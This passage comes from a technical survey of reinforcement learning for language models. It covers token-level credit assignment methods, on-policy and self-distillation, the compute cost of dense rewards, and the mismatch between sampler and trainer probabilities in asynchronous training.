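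SCAR assigns credit to tokens, phrases or sentences using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It replaces some of these units with blanks and scores the remaining text with the reward model. A unit's credit is the average change in score from adding it, over all possible orders of adding the units. This assumes that the reward model's scores for text with blanks show what each part contributes. An exact calculation for $N$ units needs $2^N$ scores, so Cao and colleagues approximate it and use longer units for longer texts. In their tests on sentiment control, summarisation and following instructions, SCAR learned faster and reached higher rewards than either the attention method or a single final score.

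Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged, because the Shapley values add up to the original score. Chan and colleagues give a similar proof for attention-based rewards. Both proofs compare total rewards, whereas PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onward. Ignoring earlier rewards is sound when later tokens can't affect them, but here they can, because both methods compute every token's share of the score from the finished answer.

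In a small example of how this can go wrong, an answer has two parts. The first part alone scores 0.5, and the model chooses between two versions of the second.

| Second part | Score alone | Score of the whole answer | Credit for the first part | Credit for the second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Version B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Version A makes the better answer, but version B gets more credit because it also scores well by itself. The difference goes to the first part, which the model has already written. SCAR can keep a fraction of the original score as a final reward, and in this example training favours version A only if that fraction is more than half. Attention shares cause less trouble because, as long as they stay the same whatever the model writes, late tokens only get smaller updates in the right direction.

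In October 2026, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, used derivatives instead. Their method, DATC, works backward through the frozen reward model to find how a small change in each token's input would change the score. It converts this into a number $d_t$, which estimates how much the score would rise if the policy made the sampled token slightly more likely at the expense of the alternatives. The advantage of token $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens is then

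$$A \cdot T \cdot \frac{\exp(A\,d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\exp(A\,d_i/\tau)},$$

where $A$ is the answer's GRPO advantage and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights become. The weights average 1, and the default cap is 4. A good answer's tokens all still get positive credit, but the update concentrates on those whose promotion should raise the score. In a bad answer, it concentrates on those whose suppression should.

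Hu and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-14B-Base. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response, and MT-Bench is a quality score.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 | 7.70 |
| RED | 13.2 | 22.3 | 6.93 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 | 7.99 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each answer | 32.6 | 27.0 | 7.51 |

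Shuffling the weights among tokens gives worse results than plain GRPO, so the gain depends on which tokens get the large weights. RED's poor result fits the concern about scoring unfinished text, although it comes from a single comparison in a paper proposing a rival method. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, DATC led by 0.9 points on AlpacaEval, less than the variation between its own training runs.

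Derivatives describe the effects of changes much smaller than replacing one word with another. They also share a broader limit with attention and Shapley values, which is that all three measure how parts of a fixed text affect a reward model's score. In the faulty answer to 17 × 24, the slip "62" matters because it leads the policy to write "418". Blanking out "62" leaves "418" in place, so the answer stays wrong and the slip may get little blame. RED could in principle avoid this if its reward model had learned to score prefixes by their likely endings, which would make it a value function.

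### On-policy distillation

The log-ratio can also compare the student with a teacher, a stronger model whose probabilities the student should match. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so it is not trained to recover from its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores their tokens.

The scores come from the reverse KL divergence between student $\pi_\theta$ and teacher $\pi_T$. It is called "reverse" because the samples come from the student:

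$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right].$$

Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the expected sum of the token rewards

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The reward includes the student's probability, but differentiating that term adds nothing to the gradient on average, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't. Training can therefore treat the reward as a fixed number. If the student wrote "62" with probability 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05/0.20), or −1.39. This reward is the usual KL penalty, with a teacher in place of the reference model and no outcome reward.

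The exact gradient credits each token with its own reward and all later ones. *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) uses only the token's own reward. At every prefix, the expected update then reduces the divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities. This update doesn't account for whether a token leads into text where the two models disagree more, but a student that matched the teacher at every prefix would still be optimal.

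They started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after supervised training on 400,000 examples. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. They also cite the Qwen team's comparison, in which a similar model reached 74.4% with distillation and 67.6% with reinforcement learning.

Another of their experiments used distillation to recover a behaviour that an earlier stage of training had damaged. Training on a company's internal documents had lowered the model's score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the version of the model before that training raised the score to 83%, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

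These gains need a teacher that already has the skill. The reward is highest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so nothing in it favours a solution that the teacher would consider unlikely. Reinforcement learning on outcomes can find such solutions, and several developers now use the two in sequence. Lambert describes the recipe, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

1. Supervised fine-tuning produces a shared starting model.
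2. The developer trains copies of this model into specialists for different domains, first with further fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning.
3. A single student writes answers in all the domains, and the specialist for each domain scores the tokens.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this recipe, and Lambert says that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it. The specialists explore while training on outcome rewards, and a single student then learns from all of them through dense rewards. Starting the specialists and the student from the same model should help, because differences between a specialist's probabilities and the student's are then more likely to come from the specialist's training than from unrelated differences in style.

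### A model as its own teacher

The teacher can also be the student itself with additional information in its context, such as a worked solution or an error message. Writing $c$ for this information, the reward for a token is

$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the information changed the model's output only by removing the failures, this reward would again be the change in the log probability of success. A model that has been shown that 17 × 24 is 408 should assign a lower probability to "minus 62" than one that hasn't.

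SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), uses the feedback that many tasks already provide. When a program fails, the current model is given the runtime error and computes new probabilities for the tokens of the failed attempt. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the error message toward these new ones. If a task returns only pass or fail, SDPO uses a successful attempt at the same problem as the feedback. On scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming, SDPO needed fewer samples than training on outcomes alone and reached higher accuracy. On single hard questions at test time, it matched the success rate of repeated independent sampling with a third of the attempts.

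For agents, the extra information can be written advice. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the agent act without advice, then score its tokens using the same weights with a description of relevant skills in the context. Their method, ADRS, shifts the scores to sum to zero within each turn and rescales them. GRPO sums the rewards of each run, so adding these scores to the outcome reward would have no effect. ADRS adds them to the advantages of individual tokens instead.

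The table gives results, in percent, for a 3-billion-parameter model on the household simulator ALFWorld, seven sets of search questions, and the simulated shop WebShop.

| Method | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.9 | 31.7 | 0.8 |
| No training, skill text in the prompt | 28.9 | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| Self-distillation alone | 28.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| GRPO | 75.0 | 36.4 | 63.3 |
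| GRPO plus self-distillation | 81.2 | 44.6 | 66.4 |
| ADRS | 94.5 | 44.1 | 76.6 |

The search figure for ADRS is the mean of its seven scores, which is lower than the average of 45.0 the paper reports. Most of the gain over GRPO on search comes from one of the seven sets. The improvement on ALFWorld is more convincing because it also appears with two other models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ADRS reached 96.1% on ALFWorld and GRPO reached 81.2%, but on WebShop an earlier self-distillation method, SDAR, did better than ADRS (82.8% against 79.7%).

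### Likely tokens and useful tokens

The main objection to all these rewards is that a token can be likely under the teacher without helping to solve the task. Suppose a student begins its last sentence with "Therefore" 20% of the time and its teacher does so 60% of the time. The reward for the word is ln(3), or +1.10. If the correct "72" had a probability of 0.30 under the student and 0.60 under the teacher, its reward would be only +0.69. "Therefore" doesn't change the chance of reaching 408, so a reward that measured this chance would be zero for that word. Zhang's survey of credit assignment accordingly classes probability ratios, like judges, as proxies for credit.

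In pure distillation this may do little harm, since the aim is to copy the teacher and a competent teacher's habits mostly work. But self-distillation alone did poorly on ALFWorld because the teacher, the model with the skill text in its prompt, was weak. It succeeded only 28.9% of the time, and self-distillation brought the student to 28.1%. The method itself failed more clearly on search questions, where the student fell from 31.7% to zero even though the teacher answered 23.9% correctly.

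Adding outcome rewards makes up for some of this, but not reliably. Adding self-distillation to GRPO raised ALFWorld success from 75.0% to 81.2% with the 3-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 46.1% to 32.0% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

ADRS includes a gate meant to answer this objection. The gate compares the returns of runs whose tokens the teacher gave high probabilities with the returns of runs whose tokens it gave low ones, and it reduces the weight of the teacher's scores if higher probabilities don't go with higher returns. One version computes a single gate for all the runs at the same prompt. By the paper's formulas, that gate cancels out, because ADRS later rescales the scores within the same group of runs. The other version compares turns that start from the same state, so its gate can vary within a group. But it applies to a whole turn, so it can't separate the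 useful tokens in the turn from the merely likely ones. In one experiment on ALFWorld, success was 82.8% without the teacher, 87.5% with ungated scores and 89.8% with the gate, so most of the gain came from the scores themselves.

ADRS also scores tokens by the teacher's probability alone, without dividing by the student's. A routine word with probability 0.99 then ranks above an action word with probability 0.50, even if the skill text raised the action word's probability from 0.10 and left the routine word's unchanged. Dropping the student's probability also favours always choosing the teacher's most likely token, whereas the log-ratio is highest on average when the student matches the teacher's whole distribution.

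Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined the log-ratio on four successful ALFWorld runs, separating the words for actions and objects from the rest. After 150 training steps, the average log-ratio was +0.46 for objects, −0.86 for actions and nearly zero for other words. They take the large values as evidence that the signal concentrates on the words that matter. But the negative value for actions is a problem, because it means that the skill text lowered the model's probability for the actions in these successful runs, on average. A reward based on that ratio would have penalised them. The sample contains only 32 action tokens, and an action that works need not be the one that the advice recommends, but this is the kind of error we would expect if the objection is right.

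## What intermediate rewards cost in compute

A teacher's probabilities can be a poor guide to which tokens help, but they cost only one extra pass over text that already exists. Sampled continuations measure the effect on success directly, but they can make a training round more than ten times as expensive. To be worth this, a dense reward has to save enough rounds. Gholipour and colleagues write the time that a synchronous run needs to reach a target accuracy as

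$$T_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(T_{\text{roll}}^{(t)} + T_{\text{rew}}^{(t)} + T_{\text{upd}}^{(t)} + T_{\text{sync}}^{(t)}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of rounds. The four terms are the times for generating answers, scoring them, updating the weights and copying the new weights to the sampler. Dense rewards lengthen the scoring, and some also add generation or a second model to train. In return, they are meant to reduce $N$.

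### Why writing a token takes longer than scoring it

A forward pass, which computes a model's probabilities, takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, whether the model is writing the token or scoring it. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about four. Writing requires more memory traffic than scoring because each token depends on the ones before it, so the processor has to write them one at a time and read every weight from memory for each one. When scoring a finished answer, the processor can use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens at once.

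A model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. A processor that reads 2 terabytes per second and in practice performs 150 trillion operations per second, roughly an Nvidia A100, needs 7 milliseconds to read the weights. It must do this once per token, so writing one answer of 8,000 tokens takes at least 56 seconds, while scoring the same answer takes about 0.75 seconds. If the processor writes 16 answers side by side, they share each reading of the weights, so writing all 16 still takes about 56 seconds, roughly five times the 12 seconds needed to score them.

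*SortedRL* (2026) also identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit, and notes that the engine has to keep reloading the key-value cache, which stores results from earlier tokens. Each answer has its own cache, so generating answers in parallel doesn't reduce this reloading. Larger batches still narrow the overall gap between generation and scoring speed. Kazemnejad and colleagues say modern engines generate up to 5,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, about half the scoring speed in this example.

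Uneven answer lengths add waiting time. In one training step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *EfficientRollout* (2026), half of the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds.

### A budget for 16 answers

Suppose a round consists of 16 answers of 8,000 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens in total. Let one unit be the time a forward pass takes over 1,000 tokens, and assume that for the same number of tokens a backward pass takes two units and generation takes five. Generating the answers then takes 640 units. Training on them requires a forward and a backward pass, which takes 384 units and brings the total to 1,024. This total excludes time spent waiting, copying weights and running the checker.

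Suppose the system samples eight continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points in every answer. The continuations average 4,000 tokens, so each answer needs 320,000 extra tokens, and all 16 need 5.12 million.

| Reward | Extra work | Extra units | Whole round, relative to outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | none | 0 | 1.0 |
| Step judge, same size as the policy | one forward pass | 128 | 1.1 |
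| Teacher, same size | one forward pass | 128 | 1.1 |
| Teacher, four times as large | one larger forward pass | 512 | 1.5 |
| Critic, same size | two forward passes, one backward | 512 | 1.5 |
| PRIME's reward model and reference model | three forward passes, one backward | 640 | 1.6 |
| Eight continuations from ten points | 5.12 million generated tokens | 25,600 | 26 |

The last figure overstates the slowdown because 1,280 continuations fill a batch much better than 16 answers do. At two units per 1,000 tokens, which matches the speed Kazemnejad and colleagues cite, the whole round would still take 11 times as long.

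The methods rank differently by memory use. Continuations need no extra model, and a judge or teacher needs memory only for its weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at 7 billion parameters. A critic also needs memory for gradients and optimiser data because it is being trained. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the total for a critic of the same size at 112 gigabytes, which doubles the memory needed for training.

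A judge, teacher or critic can score every step in a single pass, so the compute it needs depends on the length of the answer and not on the number of steps. A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring needs more compute, since it also has to generate tokens. The compute needed for continuations is proportional to both the length of the answer and the number of steps. If answers double in length and the system keeps the same distance between points, there are twice as many points and each continuation is twice as long, so the 5.12 million extra tokens become about 20 million.

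Trees reduce the compute needed because each branch also serves as a training answer. *R²-Searcher* (2026) calculates that a branch from a randomly chosen step in an answer of $D$ steps has $(D-1)/2$ steps left to write on average, so it takes $(D-1)/2D$ of the compute for a full answer, or 45% when there are ten steps. The compute for 16 separate answers is therefore enough for eight full answers and 17 branches. That makes 25 answers in all, in line with the paper's figure of about 1.5 times as many answers for the same compute. This assumes that the engine keeps the cache for the shared prefix, as in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), where the system generates only the text after the branch point.

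### Measured overheads

Published measurements use different models, answer lengths and baselines. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) timed a conventional step judge. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses a proof checker that reports which proof steps are valid. The table lists these and other overheads, with estimates from the budget for two methods. Where it gives two ratios, the first is for ALFWorld and the second for SearchQA.

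| Method | Policy and hardware | Baseline | Time per step, relative to baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | 1.1 billion parameters, same hardware for both | PPO | up to 5 | Kazemnejad and colleagues |
| VinePPO | 7 billion, same hardware for both | PPO | up to 2 | Kazemnejad and colleagues |
| Segment method, chains | 4 billion | GRPO | 2.0 and 3.4 | Jung and colleagues |
| Segment method, trees | 4 billion | GRPO | 2.1 and 3.3 | Jung and colleagues |
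| CriticSearch, a judge of every turn | 4 billion | GRPO | 1.4 and 2.3 | Jung and colleagues |
| ProVer | 4 billion | GRPO | 1.1 and 1.6 | Jung and colleagues |
| Step judge, 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion on 8 H200s, judge on 8 more | GRPO | 1.7 | Ding and colleagues |
| Proof checker | theorem-proving models | GRPO | about 1 | *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* |
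| In-context critic | 1.7 billion | PPO, ordinary critic | not reported | Manvi and colleagues |
| PRIME | any, reward model of equal size | outcome reward only | 1.6 | estimate from the budget |
| Teacher scoring | any, teacher one to four times as large | outcome reward only | 1.1 to 1.5 | estimate from the budget |

VinePPO's slowdown is far smaller than the budget for continuations implies, because its answers to school and competition problems were much shorter than 8,000 tokens and the PPO baseline already includes the compute for a critic. The slowdown would be larger relative to GRPO, which has no critic.

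Token counts can be a misleading measure of compute. On ALFWorld, the tree method generated 35% fewer tokens per step than GRPO but took more than twice as long. Jung and colleagues attribute the extra time to branching in sequence and restoring the environment. ProVer generated only 2% more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld and 17% more on SearchQA. Its judge, a commercial model, cost 4 cents per step on ALFWorld, or $4 for the 100-step run. CriticSearch's judge, which scored every turn, cost 17 cents per step.

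A training step took 46.8 seconds with GRPO and 80.8 seconds with the step judge, which also doubled the number of processors from eight to 16. Each step therefore used about 3.5 times as many processor-seconds. When three training runs shared the judge, a step took 84.0 seconds, and each run used about 2.4 times as many processor-seconds per step as GRPO. Ding and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable for a rise from 61.2% to 64.4% on MATH-500. However, averaging the judge's scores into a single reward per answer reached 64.0%, so crediting parts of the answer separately added little.

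Manvi and colleagues identify memory as the in-context critic's main resource demand, because the critic reads up to 32 answers of up to 32,000 tokens each. It would also take more time, since attention compares every token with all earlier ones. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, putting the budget's 16 answers in one context of 128,000 tokens would make each of the critic's passes use about three times as much compute.

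A process reward model also has to be trained before the policy can use it. Math-Shepherd labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight continuations per step. At five steps per solution, this would be 40 continuations per solution, or 17.6 million in total. A run that generates 512 answers per update, like the *DeepSeek-R1* experiment, generates 440,000 answers in about 860 updates. Labelling in advance therefore takes about as much compute as sampling 40 continuations per answer during those 860 updates. In a longer run, the reward model takes less compute than sampling continuations, provided that it stays accurate as the policy changes.

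Yuan and colleagues avoided this computation by using only outcome labels, on eight answers to each of 33,000 problems. They also found that dropping the reference model saved a forward pass without reducing accuracy on their tasks.

### Gains at equal cost

VinePPO has the clearest result in wall-clock time. On the same hardware, it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the 1.1-billion-parameter model and about two thirds of the time with the 7-billion-parameter model. Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned the settings for PPO, which makes the result more convincing. Sampling more continuations per point slowed each update but shortened the total training time.

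Guo and colleagues compared their chain method with GRPO at equal wall-clock time on grade-school problems and found a large advantage for the chain method. But one part of it, giving credit only to tokens that the policy considered unlikely, needs no continuations, and this change alone raised GRPO's accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%. The full chain method reached 56.7%, so the continuations account for only about three of the eleven points between it and plain GRPO. At equal wall-clock time, GRPO with this change would probably come much closer to the chain method. Very fine segments were only slightly better than moderately fine ones, which suggests that a few branch points per answer can be enough.

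The segment methods did less well on agent tasks. In experiments by Jung and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.4% with trees and 60.6% with chains, compared with 60.1% for GRPO, but each step took two to three times as long as with GRPO on ALFWorld and SearchQA. The 2-billion-parameter model did worse with both methods than with GRPO. The paper proposes a competing method, which is a reason for caution, but the difference in time per step is large.

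ProVer's control experiment gives GRPO as many extra runs as ProVer uses, but not as much training time. On SearchQA, each ProVer update took 62% longer than a GRPO update. Every method stopped at 100 updates, so GRPO could have made about 160 in the time ProVer took. The extra runs improved GRPO only slightly, but longer training might have helped more.

Tree search has stronger evidence from comparisons at equal token counts. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) branches from steps where the model is uncertain. For the same number of generated tokens, this searched more efficiently than sampling independent answers, and training with it gave better results in mathematics and programming. However, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that for a fixed budget, more branches mean fewer attempts started from scratch, so the policy explores less.

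PRIME took 40% as many steps as outcome-only training to reach the same training reward. If each step takes 1.6 times as long, as in the budget, PRIME needs about 65% as much compute. Checking proofs step by step adds almost no compute, because the checker already has to run for the outcome reward, but for one of the two starting models the improvement was marginal.

Zhang says that no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed amount of compute is better used on more answers with crude credit or on fewer answers with precise credit. He conjectures that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as answers get longer. This may depend on how the method estimates credit. As answers get longer, the compute for a judge or critic stays roughly constant relative to the compute for the answers, whereas continuations at fixed distances take a growing amount relative to the answers. If the conjecture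 holds for any methods that use continuations, it is probably those that check only a few points, like ProVer.

Most papers' results make it hard to tell whether intermediate rewards justify their extra compute. Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment, which are not a random sample. Forty included a baseline that gives the same credit to the whole answer or run, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, while 21 matched them in part. Twenty-one papers reported the extra compute as a number, two gave a numerical proxy, twelve described it only in words and six left it out. Only ten papers repeated their training runs, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. Gholipour and colleagues found a similar gap in work on generating answers with less compute, where only 12 of 80 methods had measurements of both the compute used to generate answers and how much the model learned from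 them. They recommend comparing the total compute needed to reach a set accuracy, which would account for both slower steps and fewer steps.

### The incentive to reuse samples

Generation takes 62.5% of the time in the budget without dense rewards, and measurements from 2026 are close to this. *EfficientRollout* found 58% to 71% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *TAILROLL* (November 2026), generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a training step, or 62%, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. *SortedRL* reports up to 70% with the same limit on answer length. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least half the time even with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four older A40 processors.

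Generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic in the budget, much less than its share of processor time, because the processors spend so much of that time reading memory. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning as a whole also has a smaller share of operations than of processor-hours. He reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. If 60% of that 55% went to generating answers, generation would use a third of the two companies' compute. The true share is probably lower, since post-training also includes other work.

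A laboratory can therefore save compute mainly by generating fewer answers. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), an update took roughly 104 to 115 seconds with every method, and only generation time varied. Laboratories also increasingly run generation and training in parallel to avoid idle time (*ReFlow*, 2026).

Reusing answers saves even more compute. In the budget, a second update on the same 16 answers takes 384 units, while a round with new answers takes 1,024. With eight continuations from each of ten points, a new round takes 26,624 units, so reusing the answers and their credits takes about a seventieth of the compute. The incentive to keep training on old samples is therefore strongest for the dense rewards that take the most compute.

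## Why samples stop matching the model being trained

Reusing old samples is one of several reasons the sampler and the trainer give the same token different probabilities. The sampler may also have older weights, round its sums differently, or exclude unlikely tokens when sampling. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few selected sub-networks called experts, the sampler and the trainer may even select different experts for the same token. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources: repeated updates on one batch, generation that runs in parallel with training, and differences between the two engines when their weights are equal. The third is called *training-inference mismatch*.

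The importance ratio splits accordingly. Let $\mu$ be the sampler's probability for a token and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's probability under the same weights that the sampler had. Then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}.$$

Suppose the sampler drew a token with probability 0.100, and the trainer would have given it 0.110 with the same weights. After some updates, the trainer gives it 0.132. The ratio of the trainer's current probability to the sampler's is 1.32, which is the product of a factor of 1.2 from the updates and a factor of 1.1 from the difference between the two engines.

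### Several updates on one batch

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with GRPO and varied the number of updates per round, which affects the first factor. Each round had 2,048 answers, which the trainer used in one update or split across four or 16. The table shows each run's best accuracy in percent. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Updates per round | Answers per update | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic |
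|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 96.6 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 512 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 96.0 | 46.3 |
| 16 | 128 | 53.4 | 40.0 | 92.2 | 61.1 |

Part of this loss has causes other than mismatch. An update on 128 answers is noisier than one on 2,048, and 16 updates at the same learning rate move the weights further than one does. But when Jin and colleagues weighted tokens by a capped importance ratio, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell only from 71.3% to 62.9%, so mismatch probably accounts for much of the drop. Even in the first row, the samples did not match the trainer exactly, because the sampler used 8-bit numbers and the trainer used 16-bit ones.

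A laboratory can keep the samples matched to the model by making only one update per round of generated answers, but it then gives up the extra updates it could have made from the same answers.

### Generating while training

A synchronous system waits for the last answer in each batch. Copying the weights then blocks both the sampling and training engines, as Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* explains. Asynchronous systems remove these waits. AReaL's samplers, for example, generate continuously without waiting for updates.

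Asynchronous training is much faster than synchronous training. verl's *Recipe* for fully asynchronous training reports a speed-up of 2.35 to 2.67 times for a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 processors, without a significant effect on results. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.40 times the throughput of synchronous training. If generation takes 62% of a step and training 38%, running them side by side can speed up the step by a factor of at most 1.6. The rest of the gain probably comes from no longer waiting for the longest answers and from dividing the processors better between the two jobs. According to the blog post *Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?*, the developers of GLM-5, Ring-1T, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 all used asynchronous training at scale.

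Samples become stale when the trainer updates the model before using them. If an agent's run takes 30 minutes and the trainer makes an update every minute, the run's first tokens are 30 updates old when it finishes, and older still if the run then waits in a queue. Shen and colleagues describe training with a lag of 2 and 8 updates on mathematics and 64 on tool use. Lag measures the number of updates, not how much the model's probabilities changed, so a lag of 64 with a low learning rate can matter less than a lag of 4 with a high one.

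Some systems, including PipelineRL and Miles, install new weights in the sampler while it is still generating answers. Suppose the sampler writes the first third of an answer with version 10 of the weights, the second with version 11 and the last with version 12. If the trainer has reached version 13, the three parts are 3, 2 and 1 updates old. The answer is then 2 updates old on average, compared with 3 if the sampler had used version 10 throughout.

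If the sampler switches to new weights partway through an answer, no single version of the model generates the whole answer. The key-value cache entries for earlier tokens also come from the old weights. The sampler can recompute them after each switch, which takes time, or keep them, in which case later tokens depend on both old and new weights.

Answers like this also make it hard to separate the two factors of the importance ratio. To compute $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the example, the trainer would have to reload versions 10, 11 and 12. If it no longer has them, it can compute only the product, 1.32 in the earlier example, and not how much came from the updates and how much from the engines. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* studies this problem and finds that the limits a system sets for one factor then interfere with those for the other. One of its fixes is to keep snapshots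 of old weights, which requires storage and additional forward passes.

The simplest way to control staleness is to cap it. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* advises starting with a queue that allows a lag of about one step, and lengthening the queue only if generation is holding up training. A tight cap brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training was meant to remove.

Sending new weights to the sampler more often also helps, if the transfer is quick. In Jin and colleagues' asynchronous experiments, the trainer sent its weights after every fourth update. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a system that trains only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The smallest adapters take up a few megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full 7-billion-parameter model, so the system can send them between machines through ordinary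 cloud storage. The drawback is that the rest of the model's weights stay fixed.

### The order of additions

The second factor can differ from 1 even when both engines have exactly the same weights. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, give an example in bfloat16 (BF16), the 16-bit format most common in training. Just above 2, the next number that BF16 can store is 2.015625. Consider adding 0.0078125, half of that gap, to 2 twice:

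- From left to right, 2 + 0.0078125 lies exactly halfway between two storable numbers, and the tie rounds to 2. The second addition rounds to 2 again, so the result is 2.
- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.015625. Adding this to 2 gives 2.015625.

A language model computes sums with thousands of terms at every layer, and the two engines order them differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which introduces an exactly matching sampler called VeXact, traces the differences to two causes. First, the engines use different kernels, the small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor. Second, a single kernel can change the order of its sums. Some kernels add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Others split the work differently for different batch sizes, so the probability of a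 token can depend on how many other answers the sampler is writing.

Some architectures add a larger difference. In models with Gated DeltaNet layers, an alternative to ordinary attention, the trainer processes text in chunks while the sampler updates a running state token by token. The two algorithms would give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) compared the outputs of one such layer under both algorithms and found that individual values differed by up to 0.25.

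### How large the differences are

The VeXact paper traces one sentence from Qwen3-8B's answer to a competition problem: "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The sampler always took its most likely token. For most of the words, the two engines' log-probabilities were nearly equal, but at "that" they disagreed about which token was most likely:

| Position | Sampler's most likely token | Trainer's most likely token | Trainer's probability for its own choice |
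|---|---|---|---|
| after "The problem states" | "that" | a colon and two line breaks | 0.56 |

The trainer therefore gave "that" a probability of at most 0.44 and would have ended the clause there. In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability between the two engines was small, but the largest in a batch could approach 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means one probability is 2.7 times the other, for example 0.30 in one engine and 0.11 in the other.

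Extreme differences between training and inference log-probabilities are far more common in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) loaded the same weights into a typical training engine and a typical inference engine, both using BF16. They compared the log-probabilities of the 256 most likely tokens at 6,000 positions for a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, and a 14-billion-parameter dense model.

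| Difference in log-probability | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Share above 1 | 0.0001% | 1.52% |
| Largest | 1.00 | 10.47 |

Most of these 256 tokens are unlikely to be sampled at any given position, so Yu and colleagues also examined about 12 million tokens that each model had actually sampled, and measured the difference in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The difference was above 1 for 0.028% of the dense model's tokens and 1.13% of the other model's, or about 2 and 90 tokens in an 8,000-token answer. The models differ in size as well as architecture, but size alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

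The size of the log-odds difference depends little on how confident the model is, but its effect on the importance ratio depends on this a great deal. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ the trainer's log-odds minus the sampler's, the ratio caused by the engines is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

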